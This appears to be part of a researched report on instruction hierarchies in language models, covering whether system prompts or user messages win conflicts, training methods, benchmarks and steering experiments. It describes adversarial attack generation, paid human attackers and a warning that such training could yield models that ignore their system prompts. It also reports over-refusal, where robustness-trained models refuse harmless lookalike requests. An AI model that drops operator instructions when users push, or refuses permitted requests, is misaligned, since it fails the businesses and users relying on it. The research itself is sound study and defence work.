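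The main results include three instruction-following benchmarks, on which Microsoft also ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 69 | 50 |
| AdvancedIF | 85 | 86 |
| MultiChallenge | 53 | 57 |

None of the three benchmarks specifically tests conflicts between instructions from different parties. AdvancedIF includes system prompts, but Microsoft's score of 85 isn't comparable with the 42.4% that Llama 4 Maverick scored on the benchmark's system-prompt conversations. Microsoft's score counts individual criteria across the whole benchmark, while Maverick's counts only replies that meet every criterion, a much stricter standard. The Microsoft model's score of 53 on MultiChallenge, which tests multi-turn conversations, suggests that it still has trouble with longer exchanges.

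Microsoft also had people compare the model's replies with those of other models on 1,276 tasks, 30% of which had several turns. The raters scored how well each reply followed explicit and implicit instructions. Some tasks came from logs of the Copilot assistant, after Microsoft had filtered out adversarial prompts. This filtering would have removed many of the sharper conflicts.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

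Three months later, Microsoft published an explicit order. It opened its draft code to public consultation on September 14, 2026. The document runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, an analysis for companies that deploy AI, describes its chain of command:

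1. The code itself.
2. The policies of operators, meaning those who build products or access services through the programming interface for Microsoft's MAI models.
3. The preferences of users.

Text from tools, files, websites and other AI systems has no authority by default. If a model can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task.

The French shop is an operator, so its language policy ranks above the customer's preference. Meta gives the same order for Muse, and Microsoft's June report seems to imply it. A shop that writes "Answer in French" may mean it as a firm policy or as a default, and it remains unclear how the model should tell which.

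The draft code can't have been the source of the "predefined priorities" in the June MAI-Thinking-1 report. As Hennis notes, Microsoft stated in September that it was not using the document to train its models. It planned a revised version for around the end of 2026, to guide models developed in 2027 and later. The draft still makes the natural reading of "predefined priorities" more plausible, because Microsoft is unlikely to have reversed its ranking in three months and could have used the same order in training from an internal document.

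Microsoft also calls the code a "north star" and doesn't guarantee that its current models follow it. So if an MAI model answered the customer in English in a test, that would be evidence of how the model behaves, but it wouldn't change what Microsoft has said it intends.

The code also applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. For example, a shop that gets Llama 4 through Microsoft's catalog can't rely on the code to find out whether its system prompt should take priority over a customer's request.

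## Can steerability training teach a model whose instruction wins a conflict?

Steerability training can teach a model whose instruction wins if the training data include conflicts and most of the labels favor the same party. Experiments on small models suggest that examples with compatible instructions shift a model's behavior in conflicts slightly toward the system prompt, and that labeled conflicts shift it much further.

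### What a preference pair can teach

The formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods Meta used for Llama 3, shows why the conflicts matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, as follows:

L = −E [ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

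- **x** is the input, which here means the system prompt and the conversation so far.
- **y⁺** is the preferred reply and **y⁻** the rejected one.
- **π(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to input x.
- **π₀(y|x)** is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- **β** is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy.
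- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability.
- **log** is the natural logarithm, and **E** is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The expression inside σ is a margin that measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy toward the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the margin for a pair to 2, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.13.

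The formula has no term for which party gave which instruction. Both parties' instructions are in x, and the loss depends only on which reply is marked with the plus sign, so any ranking of the parties has to come from the labels.

Consider two rules an annotator might follow. Under a system-first rule, the better reply is the one that satisfies the system prompt, and the user's request only breaks ties. A user-first rule is the reverse. For the French-only shop, they give these labels:

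| User's message | Replies to compare | System-first prefers | User-first prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are these boots waterproof?" | Answer in French, or answer in English | French | French |
| "Are these boots waterproof?" | Answer in French, or French text about delivery times | The answer | The answer |
| "Are these boots waterproof? Answer in English." | Answer in French, or answer in English | French | English |

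Two models can behave identically in the first two rows and differ only in the third. If the dataset contains only pairs like the first two, every term in the loss is the same for both models, so the loss doesn't favor either one. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies has the same problem, because both rules select the same replies to imitate.

The argument assumes that one of the two replies satisfies both parties, which isn't always true. Suppose an annotator has to choose between an English answer about the boots and French text about delivery times. The instructions are compatible, but each reply breaks one of them, so the choice still ranks one instruction above the other. Meta's annotators compared replies that models had written, so Llama 3's data may well contain some comparisons like this. An annotator who picked the English answer may just have found it more useful, but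 training on that choice would still push the model toward favoring the user.

### Twenty conflicts among 1,000 pairs

A few conflicts can outweigh many compatible cases. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 980 compatible and 20 conflicts. Annotators preferred the reply that followed the system prompt in 15 of the conflicts and the reply that followed the user in the other 5. Suppose also that each rule predicts its favored label with probability 0.9, to allow for mistakes.

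A label for the system prompt then has probability 0.9 under the system-first rule and 0.1 under the user-first rule, so it is nine times as likely under the first. A label for the user counts against the system-first rule by the same factor. Taking logarithms and adding up gives:

15 ln 9 − 5 ln 9 = 10 ln 9 ≈ 22 nats

A nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms, and 22 nats correspond to odds of about 3.5 billion to one. Each of the 980 compatible pairs has the same probability under both rules, so it contributes ln 1, or 0 nats, and adding more such pairs would not change the total. A developer could therefore accurately describe the compatible pairs, which make up 98% of the dataset, without disclosing anything in it that bears on priority.

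The calculation compares only two rules, but a real model could learn others. Following the system prompt three times out of four, for example, fits these labels slightly better than the system-first rule, by about 1.8 nats. The five exceptions might also have something in common. If all five are about language and the other 15 are about forbidden topics, a model could learn that users may change the language but not the topic, which might be what the annotators intended.

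Training adjusts the model's weights a little for each example, rather than comparing rules and picking the likelier one. Twenty examples may not change the weights enough to produce consistent behavior.

### How conflicts can enter ordinary steerability data

Developers describe three main kinds of steerability training: varied system prompts, personas, and consistency over many turns. None of them requires conflicting instructions, but conflicts can occur unintentionally in all three.

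Training on varied system prompts rewards a model for changing its replies when the system prompt changes. Conflicts can arise when a developer attaches system prompts to existing conversations without checking that they fit. If a prompt asking for brief replies is attached to a conversation where the user requests a 2,000-word essay, the reply in the dataset determines which instruction the model is trained to follow. A reply kept from the original conversation will be long, so the example favors the user's instruction. A new reply, written by a model that saw the system prompt, could follow either one. Alibaba's "general" system prompts for Qwen2.5 could have produced such mismatches, unless the company filtered them out.

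Persona training rewards replies that sound like the character and keep to what the character would know. A conflict arises when the user asks the model to drop the persona. An annotator judging the acting will prefer a reply that stays in character, while one judging helpfulness may prefer a reply that breaks character.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) created cases like this on purpose for *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. They collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants, then had a model write about five compatible and five conflicting user messages for each. One system prompt describes Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbor who communicates only in quacks and gestures, and a conflicting message orders him to speak English and reveal his true identity. A dataset of ordinary role-play could contain a few such messages by chance, and a report that described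 it only as "role-play data" would still be accurate.

Consistency training, such as Ghost Attention or the judgments of Llama 3's annotators, favors late replies that still fit an early instruction. Longer conversations give the user more chances to ask for something different. If a shop's system prompt requires another language and a customer asks for English at turn 12, an annotator told to look for consistency will probably count an English reply as a lapse. The label then favors the system prompt, although nobody has decided that the shop's instructions should take priority over the customer's.

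The model may learn from such labels to follow the earliest instruction rather than the one with the most authority, since both rules fit the labels equally well. It would then keep giving short answers to a user who first asked for them and later wanted long ones.

### Does training on system-prompt rules alone change behavior in conflicts?

One early test of system-prompt training is *RNR* (2024), short for "roles and rules", by researchers at Amazon and Georgia Tech. They built their data in three steps:

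1. Take a user's instruction from a public dataset, either Alpaca or Ultrachat.
2. Have Claude 2 write a system prompt to go with it, consisting of a role and up to eight rules.
3. Have Claude 2 write a reply that carries out the instruction and obeys the system prompt.

They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on the results and, for comparison, another on Claude 2's replies to the same instructions without system prompts. A judge model checked whether each reply to 1,350 test prompts, in three sets, obeyed every rule in its system prompt. The average pass rate rose from 47.1% to 64.7% with the Alpaca instructions and from 52.6% to 66.3% with Ultrachat.

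These are large gains in system-prompt adherence. But Claude 2 wrote each system prompt to suit an existing instruction, so most of the training examples must have been compatible. The researchers wrote most of the test prompts in a similar way and didn't score conflicts separately. Some rules do anticipate difficult users, such as a career coach's instruction to end the conversation if the user is rude, but a rude user hasn't necessarily asked for anything the system prompt forbids. *RNR* therefore shows that compatible examples improve adherence, but not how they affect the model's behavior when the system prompt and the user conflict.

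Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They started with examples that pair a user's task with a system prompt constraint that software can check. For half of the 7,192 examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the user's message to conflict with the constraint. In one case, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted passages, and the rewritten message asks for no special formatting. The reward still depended on the system prompt's constraint, so training favored the system prompt in every conflict.

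They trained one copy of each model on this mixture with reinforcement learning, and another on the same number of compatible examples. The table gives scores on the conflict cases in IHEval, the benchmark that Meta used for Muse Spark.

| Model | Before training | Compatible examples only | Half compatible, half conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
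| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% | 53.0% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0% | 22.1% | 38.3% |

Compatible examples raised the scores by 2 to 8 points, and replacing half of them with conflicting ones added another 9 to 16. On IHEval's compatible cases, the two versions of each Qwen model scored within 1.5 points of each other, so testing only those cases would hardly have revealed which version had trained on conflicts.

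The gains from compatible examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because the models didn't have to infer which instruction takes priority. Zheng and colleagues included a sentence in the system prompt, during both training and testing, that gave it precedence in a conflict. Better scores may partly reflect better obedience to that sentence. The software also checked only the system prompt's constraint, so even the compatible examples rewarded attention to the system prompt more than to the user's task.

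The sentence has a considerable effect even without training. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 34.8% to 46.5%, a bigger gain than training on the compatible examples then added. It raised the score of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training on the mixture added only 1.5 points. A capable model can apparently apply a stated priority rule even if its training didn't make that rule the default.

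The training examples were all single-turn, but their effect carried over to longer conversations. On IHEval's multi-turn conflicts, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 40.6% to 84.5% after training on the mixture.

### The 2024 instruction hierarchy paper

Developers who want a model to follow a particular priority can write examples of conflicting instructions and label which one should win. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper that Meta and Microsoft later cited, describes a method for this. It ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. At that time the application builder wrote the system message, so the builder's instructions ranked highest.

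They divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones and built training data for each:

- **Aligned:** they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines", and placed the pieces at different levels. The model learned to give the same reply as if the whole request had been in the system message.
- **Misaligned:** they had a model write messages that tried to break a rule in the system message. The model in training learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed otherwise.

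The division between aligned and misaligned requests already reflects decisions about what builders want. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the request counts as aligned because the builder said nothing about language. Asking the same bot about the Navier-Stokes equations counts as misaligned, although the builder didn't forbid that either. Both labels are sensible, but a model can't derive them from knowing only that the system message ranks higher.

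Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without this data. The data improved robustness by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. Training on the data worked far better than using a system message that only described the hierarchy. However, the trained model also refused more harmless requests on two of the four tests that measured this, both of which used requests designed to resemble attacks.

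The labels determine which instruction the model learns to follow in a conflict, so the same conflicts could also train the opposite preference. *HIPO* (2026), a later method, has one version that rewards only compliance with the system prompt and another that rewards only usefulness to the user. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could adapt their method to produce a model that consistently ignores its system prompt. Developers can also give some violations more weight than others. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for a five-level hierarchy by adding the severity of each violation to the DPO loss.

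### IH-Challenge

OpenAI released a much harder training set in March 2026. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's newer priority order, which puts the application builder between the system message and the user. Its rule for conflicts starts with the set of all possible replies. Going down the order, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy the next party's instructions. If that would leave none, it ignores the instructions that conflict.

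In the shop example, the first step that matters leaves only French replies. A question about boots narrows these to French replies about boots. A demand for English would rule out all the remaining replies, so the model should ignore that demand and answer in French.

Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that grades the reply. The instructions are easy, such as including a certain word or never revealing a PIN, so that a failure reflects the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. During training, a second model fills the slot with a message meant to make the first model break its instruction, tests it, and revises it based on the result. The attacks get harder to resist as the first model improves. The grading program is fixed before the attack is written and checks only the higher-ranked instruction, so the grade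 always favors that instruction in a conflict.

After reinforcement learning on these tasks, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on a set of conversations where the builder and user conflict rose from 83% to 95%. The success rate of paid human attackers fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. Most of this evidence concerns people who were trying to defeat the model, which leaves some doubt about whether the results apply to an ordinary customer, such as one who can't read French.

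### Why conflict training also needs compatible cases

A model can score well on conflicts between instructions by refusing whatever looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request resembles a forbidden one, such as a request for a password that the system message says isn't confidential. Refusing such a request counts as a failure. They also trained a version of the model without these tasks.

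| Training tasks | Robustness in conflicts | Avoiding needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless lookalikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

The version without the lookalikes scored slightly higher on conflicts, although it was plainly the worse assistant. A high conflict score can therefore come partly from a habit of refusing. Compatible cases can teach a model when the ranking doesn't apply, though not which party ranks higher. *HIPO* also mixes conflicts and compatible cases, in equal numbers, and *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) uses 30,594 conflicts and 12,786 compatible cases.

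Even with the lookalikes, training lowered the rate at which evaluators preferred GPT-5 Mini's replies to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%. It also lowered a score for users' preferences in style from 46% to 40%.

### What a model may learn in place of authority

Even with consistent labels, a model can learn a shortcut. Suppose that in every training conflict the system prompt requires a format and the user objects to it. The model could learn to follow formatting instructions over objections without learning that it matters who wrote them.

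*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using the same instructions in both roles. In one example, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside tags, and the user instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred reply is the user's message inside tags. Swapping the two instructions also swaps the labels, so always favoring the same instruction doesn't help.

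They applied DPO to 9,544 such pairs and tested the models on realistic conflicts unlike those in training. Performance under conflict, as a share of performance without conflict, rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, while average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. In a few cases the models did better with a conflict than without one, a sign that they had become too defensive. Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs compatible examples too.

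Swapping the roles doesn't remove every shortcut. The system message still comes before the user's, so a model could score well by obeying whichever message comes first. This is a real risk, since *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to tell the two roles apart relied partly on the type of task and on how close a text was to the start of the input. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models and found that an instruction's position, role marker and written label each affect whether it wins, and that the pattern differs between model families.

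## Whose instructions do these models follow when system and user disagree?

Llama and Qwen models from 2024 mostly failed to follow the system prompt when a user gave a harmless instruction that contradicted it. Newer results are more mixed. Gemma 4 31B follows the system prompt, while a recent Qwen vision model rarely does once a user objects. Neither result is good evidence of what the developers wanted, because GPT-4o also failed to follow the system prompt in about half of one set of tests, even though OpenAI had published a rule that it should.

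### Three ways to build a conflict

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 system messages, selected from real use and rewritten, each paired with a five-turn conversation. In 549 of the 2,500 turns, the user's message contradicts the system message. GPT-4o graded the replies against human-written checklists. In these contradictory turns, a reply passes if it follows the system message, so a model can pass by declining the user's request.

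*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates its formatting conflicts by splitting IFEval prompts, putting the formatting rule in the system message and the question in the user's message. It then adds an incompatible formatting rule to the user's message, and software checks whether the reply obeys the system's rule. The benchmark has eight other tasks, some of which involve passwords or tool outputs and are less relevant to ordinary disagreements between system and user.

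*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the closest match to the French-only shop. In one of its six conflicts, the system message requires a response entirely in French, while the user asks for one entirely in English. The others concern capital letters, word count, number of sentences, whether to use certain words, and how often to use them. The researchers combined each conflict with 100 writing tasks and ran each combination twice, swapping the system and user demands, for 1,200 tests in all.

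The system message asks for English in half of the language tests, and the user asks for it in the other half. A model that always wrote in English would therefore follow the system message 50% of the time. A fixed preference for English can't explain a score far below that, so the model must be favoring the user's instructions or failing to follow either set.

The table gives each model's score without a conflict, then with one. It covers the plainest version of the prompts from *Control Illusion* and only the single-turn formatting task from *IHEval*.

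| Model | SysBench | IHEval, formatting | Control Illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.7% → 59.0% | 82.9% → 14.3% | 89.9% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 67.4% → 52.6% | 82.1% → 35.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not tested | not tested | 86.4% → 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% → 71.4% | 85.6% → 49.5% | 90.8% → 47.0% |

Conflicts barely lower Llama 3.1 70B's score in the first column but sharply lower it in the other two. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. In *SysBench*, a reply has to satisfy both the system message and the user when the two are compatible, but only the system message when they contradict each other, so the contradictory cases are easier in one respect. GPT-3.5 even scored higher on the contradictory cases (47.7%) than on the compatible ones (41.9%). Qin and colleagues suggest that it was acutely aware of the system message's priority, but the easier requirement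 seems at least as good an explanation.

*Control Illusion* counts only replies that satisfy the system message alone. If the system and user require different languages, a French answer with an English translation satisfies neither instruction. GPT-4o's score of 47.0% therefore doesn't mean that it followed the user in the other 53% of replies. When GPT-4o pointed out the conflict, it followed only the user 0.7% of the time and satisfied neither instruction about half the time. Qwen2.5 7B always followed the user in the language conflicts.

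None of the three studies tested Gemini or Gemma. All three also count it as an error when a model follows the user over the system prompt. That is reasonable for OpenAI's models, but the developers of Llama and Qwen had published no rule that the system prompt takes priority, so the studies assume one for those models.

### Results from 2026

These models are now old, and a low score in 2024 is a poor guide to how current models would score. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a better-controlled test of eight models, using 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about language, format, wording and style. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed them. When instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10%, for Llama 3.1 8B, to 96%.

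Their main improvement is a control in which the user's message contains both instructions. They define the effect of the system role as:

System Authority Delta = (share following the system's instruction in a conflict) − (share following the first instruction when both are in the user's message)

Suppose a model obeys the first of two conflicting instructions 40% of the time when the user writes both, and 70% of the time when the first comes from the system. The delta of +0.30 is due entirely to the system role. If the second figure were also 40%, the role would have no effect, even though the model would still follow the system prompt 40% of the time.

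| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Two Llama models | −0.26 and −0.29 |

Gemma 3's result is expected, since its chat template has no system turn. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the three Gemma 4 models tested, has a system role but still shows no effect, so adding the role was not enough to make this model rank either system or user instructions above the other.

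The evidence on newer Qwen models is mixed. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-32B satisfied 60.9% of the system message's constraints overall but only 8.4% when the user opposed them. The smaller versions did better in conflicts, with 17.3% for the 8B model and 19.1% for the 2B. The paper suggests that better obedience to users had undermined obedience to the system message. A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did much better on the text-only *IHEval*, scoring 71.1% on the conflicts in experiments by Zheng and colleagues, before any extra training or statement of priority.

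Laddha and colleagues print a reply from Qwen3.5-27B that suggests what may happen in some of these cases. Given five incompatible instructions from different sources, the model listed all five, noted that they conflicted, and chose the user's as "the most immediate and explicit instruction given in the current turn". This is only one reply, with thinking turned off, but the choice resembles the rule that Alibaba taught Qwen3 for its thinking modes, which is to follow the last flag.

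Gemini has fewer public results on harmless conflicts. The clearest is still the 86.5% that Meta reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro on *IHEval*'s mixed set of conflicts.

Current models as a group are much better than those of 2024 at keeping to the system prompt when a user contradicts it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that they did so in 84.6% of conflicts, on average. In a typical test, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks the model to say it. A customer who wants an answer in English is a different case, because they aren't testing a prohibition. The benchmark also mixes formatting rules with limits on tools and private data, so the average is a poor measure of how models handle formatting alone.

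### Do models keep following over many turns?

*SysBench* reports the share of conversations in which a model has made no mistake so far. For Qwen2.5 72B, in conversations where later turns build on earlier ones, this share fell from 78.7% after the first turn to 16.3% after the fifth. This measure falls even when a model gets no worse, so the drop alone doesn't show rapid forgetting. A model that passed each turn with probability 0.7 would get through all five only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time.

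Dividing each turn's figure by the previous one gives a fairer measure, the pass rate among conversations with no earlier mistake.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 69% | 66% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |

Qwen gets worse over five turns, while Llama doesn't. Five turns is a short conversation, though, and the conversations that reach turn five may be the easier ones, which would hide some decline.

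*IHEval* measured how obedience to a system prompt's formatting rule changes with an extra turn of conversation and with conflicting user instructions. Averaged over the main models tested, the score was 83.5% with no earlier turn and 79.6% after one earlier turn that fit the rule. It fell to 68.9% if the model's previous reply had broken the rule, and to 59.5% if the user's previous message had also contradicted it. When the current message contradicted the rule as well, the score was 17.7%. The contradiction in the current message lowered the score far more than the extra turn did, so a model can keep following its system prompt in later turns and still abandon it when the user asks for something different.

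*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B chatted with a copy of itself. Meta had reported perfect scores for Ghost Attention up to turn 20. Both results can be right because Meta asked about a name or a hobby, and a model may still give its name as Napoleon after it stops sounding like him.

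One proposed cause, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes, is that the system prompt gets a shrinking share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Qin and colleagues measured such a decline in three open models. When they relabeled the system text as user text, the attention it received barely changed, so the role marker wasn't drawing attention to it in those models.

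Persona drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several areas. Models moved away from their usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but hardly at all in coding. These models had no system prompt, so the result concerns the default persona rather than one set by a builder. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in coding sessions with thousands of steps and found that personas drifted there too, and that models stopped keeping to required formats.

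A product can also lose the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that several agent programs have failed to restore it when a user resumed a session. The persona then remains only in the transcript, and whether the model keeps it depends on what the user says next. If the model drops the persona, it would look to an outside observer as if it had followed the user over the system prompt.

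### Personas and the pull of the default assistant

A persona can fail even if the user never objects, because the model's default behavior pulls against it. IBM's researchers measured this pull. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, put one or more statements into the system prompt as principles, such as "I like pushing people around". They then asked yes-or-no questions about related statements and estimated how often the model's answers showed the trait. For steering toward a trait, the steerability index is:

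γ⁺ = [ W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺) ] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

- **p** describes the model's answers with no steering, and **pₖ** its answers with k statements in the system prompt.
- **p⁺** and **p⁻** describe a model that always shows the trait and one that never does.
- **W** is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another.

Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time, and each distribution is treated as a single number. If agreeable principles raise the figure to 95%, the index is (0.20 − 0.05)/1 = 0.15. If disagreeable principles lower it to 30%, the index in that direction is 0.50. The first index could not have exceeded 0.20, because the model already gave agreeable answers 80% of the time.

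With a single statement, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 toward the traits and 0.56 away from them. Some of that asymmetry may reflect where the model started. Plotting the index against k gives a steerability curve. The curves of more advanced models rise higher and flatten sooner, so most of the shift comes from the first statement or two. After one line about ignoring other people's needs, Llama 3 8B responded that it loved getting into debates.

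The default is harder to shift when the system prompt asks for less help. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to act as a student who struggles with math. It still answered 91% of math problems correctly, almost as many as when it played a strong student. When told to stick to one subject, Llama 3.1 8B declined only 18% of ordinary off-topic questions.

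They then strengthened the system prompt without retraining. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, computes the logits twice, once with the builder's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted logits = z(builder) + α [ z(builder) − z(default) ]

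At α = 0, the model behaves normally. Suppose a model playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron, and consider only two ways to begin its answer. The correct number has a logit of 5 with the builder's prompt and 7 with the default, while "I dunno" has 4 and 1. The number's probability is about 73% at α = 0. At α = 1, the logits become 3 for the number and 7 for "I dunno", and the number's probability drops to about 2%.

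At α = 2, the struggling student's accuracy fell from 91% to 11%, and Llama declined 81% of off-topic questions. The persona had evidently already influenced the model, but too weakly to override its default behavior. The method also changed behavior that should have stayed the same. Llama's acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 99% to 44%, although Dong and colleagues write that acceptance stays stable or even rises, and the strong student's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 75.5%.

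This makes conflict tests harder to interpret. If a footwear shop's assistant helps a customer with a tax return, it may have ranked the customer above the shop, or it may have just done what assistants usually do, without weighing the two at all. Instructions about language or format are better tests of priority, because either answer is equally helpful in general.

### Does a system prompt work as a rule or as a nudge?

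For most models, the wording of the system and user instructions affects which one they follow. This suggests that they don't apply a fixed rule such as "the system prompt comes first". In the text-generation tasks of *IHEval*, a stricter system instruction raised the average score from 28.3% to 50.6%, while a stricter user instruction lowered it to 10.4%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues varied the style of both instructions and found that invoking authority in the system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 27 points but barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's. Gemma 4 31B's obedience stayed high in all 25 combinations of styles, so it behaved most like a model applying such a rule.

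Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrowed a method from psychology to separate two effects. A system prompt might help a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones, or it might just make the model readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory measures these separately:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

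Here H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

Across 13 models, the response criterion c averaged 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing. Discrimination (d′) changed much less. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this shift in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination. In this area, then, system prompts influence a model's behavior without fully controlling it, though refusing dangerous requests is a different task from choosing between French and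 English.

In the same study, telling models to follow higher-level instructions raised the share of "hierarchy-preserving" replies only from 1.32% to 9.12%. The other 91% were not necessarily disobedient, because the judge model was given only the replies. If the system prompt required French and a customer asked for another language, a plain answer in French would not have shown the judge that the assistant had overruled the customer. Many of the requests also contained no conflict.

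Studies of models' internals show that a system prompt can have a large effect inside a model that still follows the user instead. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the internal activations of 17 models with and without various system prompts. Persona prompts substantially changed about 50% of layers on average, format prompts 45% and safety prompts 7%. A simple classifier could still tell which kind of prompt was present at every layer examined, so the activations encoded the safety prompts even though few layers changed substantially.

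System prompts changed 64% of layers in Llama 3.1 70B, against 20% in Qwen2.5 72B. Yet Llama 3.1 70B obeyed the system message in only 14.2% of the plain *Control Illusion* tests. Evidently, a model may not follow a system prompt that conflicts with the user's instructions, even if system prompts affect many of its layers when there is no conflict.

Models also retain some information about the instruction they don't follow. Using Llama 3.1 8B's activations just before it replied, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier that predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the conflict alone. Shifting the activations in a suitable direction raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model represents which instruction should take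 priority.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) got further in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. They found the attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier text) in which the user's instruction outweighed the system's. In those heads, they strengthened the stored signal from the system's instruction and weakened the user's. Without retraining, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the plain *Control Illusion* tests from 6.8% to 83.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 10.1% to 74.2%.

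These models could therefore follow the system's instruction when the method favored it. But the researchers had to specify which text to favor, and in another test they used the method to favor the party with less authority. The experiments show that the models can follow either side, but not whether their developers trained them to rank one above the other.

### From behavior to intent

A model might follow the user over the system prompt for any of three reasons. The developer may have wanted the user's instructions to take priority. The developer may never have decided which should, in which case the model generalized from other training. Or the developer may have wanted the system prompt to take priority but failed to train this well enough.

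OpenAI's published intentions allow a check on the third possibility. The Model Spec of May 2024 stated that the developer's message should take precedence over the user's. Geng and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which followed only the system's instruction in 47.0% of plain conflicts. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised this only to 63.8%. The spec's exceptions don't explain the shortfall, since an instruction that allows "no other language" leaves little room for interpretation. Someone inferring OpenAI's policy from these results would probably have concluded that it had no policy on which message takes precedence.

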